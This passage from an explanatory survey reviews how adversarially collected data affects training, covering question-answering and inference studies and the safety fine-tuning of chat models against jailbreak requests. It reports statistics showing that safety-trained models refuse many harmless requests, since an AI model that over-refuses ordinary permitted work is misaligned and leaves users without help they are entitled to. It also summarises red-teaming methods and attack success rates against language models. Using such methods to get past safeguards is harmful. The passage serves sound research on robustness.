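| ELECTRA | 3 adversarial | 20.6 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
| ELECTRA | 12 others | 29.5 | 34.5 | 35.9 |

In every row, sampling from all attempts gave better results than using only the successful ones. It also beat ordinary questions on the adversarial tests, but ordinary questions were best on the 12 other datasets. One of those 12, DROP, was collected adversarially, and without it the advantage of ordinary questions would be larger.

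Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to defeat a model may affect the data more than succeeding does. The bonus for defeating the model changed what people asked. In samples of 1,130 questions, ordinary writers produced 148 that began with "when" and 220 that began with "who", while the questions that defeated BERT included only 50 "when" questions and 159 "who" questions. BERT was probably good at dates and names, so writers who wanted the bonus learned to avoid them. A training set of successful attempts therefore has fewer of the simple questions that are common elsewhere.

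Wrong labels may have contributed too, since selecting failures tends to pick them up and other workers checked only about 20% of the questions.

Adding the 23,100 original training questions made the adversarial data much more attractive. For RoBERTa, using all attempts then scored 8.3 points higher than using ordinary questions on the adversarial tests, and only 0.7 points lower on the other 12. For BERT, the gain was 4.7 points and the loss 1.8. Successful attempts alone still lost about 6 points on the other datasets, even with the original questions in the mix. (Many of the published ELECTRA scores for these mixtures are identical to BERT's, which looks like a copying error.)

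### Twenty rounds of trying to defeat a model

A single round against a fixed model may reward people for repeating the same trick. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested whether more rounds would help. The task was to decide whether a statement follows from a paragraph, and they used only ten paragraphs so that 20 rounds could cover each one thoroughly.

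In each round, workers wrote 550 statements under each of three conditions: no model, a fixed model, and a model that the team retrained after every round. Other workers checked the labels, which left between 6,900 and 7,700 statements per condition. The team kept statements that the model judged correctly, so the adversarial sets included satisfying examples.

For the test, researchers wrote about 1,000 new statements on the same paragraphs without trying to fool a model. Training on ordinary data gave the highest accuracy over the first four rounds. By round 20, training on data collected against the regularly retrained model gave the highest accuracy, 84.4%. It produced 26% fewer errors than training on ordinary data, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for ordinary data. Human accuracy was 93.2%. Adversarial statements cost about twice as much to collect, but Wallace and colleagues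 still consider them better value.

Part of the gain was specific to the model in the experiment. ALBERT, a different model trained on the same data, reached 83.1% accuracy with ordinary statements and 85.8% with those written against the retrained model. That gap was about half as large as the first model's.

The statements written against the retrained model were also the most varied. In samples of equal size, they contained 25,600 different word pairs, compared with 24,800 for the unchanging model and 23,300 for ordinary writing. The average similarity between each statement and its closest match in the same set was 39.5 for the retrained model, 41.2 for ordinary writing and 41.9 for the unchanging model. By this measure, statements written against the unchanging model were slightly less varied than ordinary writing.

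Retraining would encourage variety because once the model has learned to handle one kind of statement, workers have to find another. The repair loop with a margin has a similar effect. But the differences in variety were small, and the statements written against the retrained model were also longer and had labels that were harder to guess without reading the paragraph. The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

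The gain didn't extend to either of two outside datasets, where models trained on any of the three sets did about as well as the original model. The results therefore conflict less with those of Kaushik and colleagues than they first appear to. Many rounds of adversarial data improved performance on the paragraphs that people wrote about, but neither study found a general improvement on outside datasets.

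### Varied requests in safety training

Safety training teaches a chat model to refuse harmful requests. Researchers often report the attack success rate, the share of adversarial harmful requests that produce a harmful answer. A model that refuses everything has a perfect rate of zero, so engineers also need to measure how often it refuses harmless requests. This measure plays much the same role as clean accuracy for an image classifier.

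Samvelyan and colleagues built 15 archives of 100 adversarial requests each. Each archive is a ten-by-ten grid of categories that holds the most effective request found for each cell, so it combines worst-case selection within cells with diverse selection across the grid. The team trained Meta's Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse the 1,200 requests in 12 of the archives, then tested it on the 300 requests in the other three.

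The attack success rate on those 300 requests fell from 92% to 0.3%, as judged by GPT-4. But all 300 came from searches against the original model. When the team ran a new search against the retrained model, 39% of the resulting requests succeeded. That is still a large improvement on 92%, but the test on existing requests greatly overstated the improvement. Tests that reuse old attacks can do the same for image classifiers.

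Scores on general knowledge and mathematics fell by less than 1 percentage point, and an automatic helpfulness score fell from 0.518 to 0.513. None of these tests measured whether the model began refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The experiment also didn't include a less varied training set for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the variety helped. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) did compare training sets in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*. They report that a model trained on their varied requests was more robust than models trained on requests from other reinforcement-learning methods.

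### The hardest half against a random half

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, tested worst-case selection more directly. They used two 2024 Llama models, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters. They gave each model 5,000 adversarial harmful requests, sampled 64 answers to each, and had three other models vote on whether each answer was harmful. They measured a request's difficulty as the share of its answers judged harmful.

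They kept the requests that had produced both harmful and safe answers, so that they could use one of the model's own safe answers as the training target. This left 2,388 requests for the larger model and 2,488 for the smaller one. They then trained each model on either the hardest half of its requests or a random half.

For the larger model, every request in the hardest half had produced a harmful answer at least 9% of the time. In the easier half, about three quarters of the requests had done so in at most 3 of 64 tries. A random half mixes severe failures with requests that the model nearly always handles safely, so it is broader than the hardest half, although nobody selected it for variety.

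In a second version of the experiment, the team added an equal number of harmless requests that look like adversarial ones, each with a helpful answer. The table shows results on held-out requests, where the harmless ones also look adversarial.

| Training set | Harmful answers, 8B | Harmless requests refused, 8B | Harmful answers, 3B | Harmless requests refused, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
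| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 91.4% |
| Hardest half and harmless | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
| Random half and harmless | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

Without harmless examples, both halves nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the models refused at least about four in five harmless requests. Even for plain harmless requests, the refusal rate rose from about 5% to between 32% and 55%. Adding the harmless examples reduced that rate to between 14% and 19%.

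The choice of half mattered more when the training data included the harmless examples. Training on the hardest half then led to about 3 percentage points fewer harmful answers than training on the random half, but 14 to 19 points more refusals of harmless requests. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the hardest requests make a model more likely to refuse anything that looks adversarial, while a broader set teaches it finer distinctions.

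Training on the hardest half may improve the trade-off between harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests, as well as making the model stricter. Suppose an engineer sent 58% of requests to the 8B model trained on the random half without harmless examples, and the rest to the one trained on the random half with them. The combined system would give harmful answers 5.1% of the time, the same rate as the 8B model trained on the hardest half with harmless examples, but it would refuse 58% of harmless requests instead of 49%. The same calculation for the 3B models gives 75% instead of 66%.

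The evidence is limited because each result seems to come from a single training run. On another set of harmful requests, the 8B model trained on the random half with harmless examples gave harmful answers more often than the original, 4.4% compared with 3.2%. The model trained on the hardest half with harmless examples did only slightly better than the original, at 2.9%. Gupta and colleagues nevertheless describe the results on all three of their safety tests as being well below the original model's.

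### How much variety is enough?

In some experiments, varying the training data did little to improve robustness. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) compared training sets with different ranges of harmful topics and adversarial styles. More variety lowered the attack success rate in some cases, but not significantly, and the amount of data had a stronger effect.

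*AttentionSwitch* (2026) tested a defence that adjusts selected internal parts of a model instead of using ordinary fine-tuning. The defended model rejected 96.4% of attacks when its harmful examples were all plain requests, and 96.6% when they also included two kinds of adversarial request. The over-refusal rates were 10.3% and 10.1%. One kind of example was enough here, though the result may not apply to fine-tuning that changes more of the model.

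Protection may carry over more easily between topics than between styles. In *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026), researchers trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to resist harmful prompts about particular demographic groups. On about 2,000 prompts outside the training set, the share it resisted rose from 32% to 73%. In a separate test, training also helped against an adversarial prompt style left out of the training data, but the final rate was lower. Similarly, *Efficient Safety Retrofitting* found that attack success varied much more between styles than between topics. Engineers who can't cover every combination may therefore do better to cover more styles. Training also carries over unevenly in detection models, which flag unsafe conversations. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) found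 that more varied safety data improved detection on some unseen tests but not on others.

Variety can also come from the harmful answers used in training. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of sampling a model's answers, then trained the model to prefer refusals over the harmful answers each method had found. The attack success rate fell from 75% to 36% with independent sampling, 41% with a competing method and 24% with the method designed to find more varied failures. The training sets may have differed in size as well as variety, because each contained whatever harmful answers its method found.

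The definition of variety affects which requests a model learns to refuse. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) defines it as the number of safety-related internal features that a training set activates. Longer prompts activate more features, so a rule that maximizes the count tends to pick long adversarial prompts. Without a correction for length, the trained model did better on adversarial prompts but worse on simple harmful questions.
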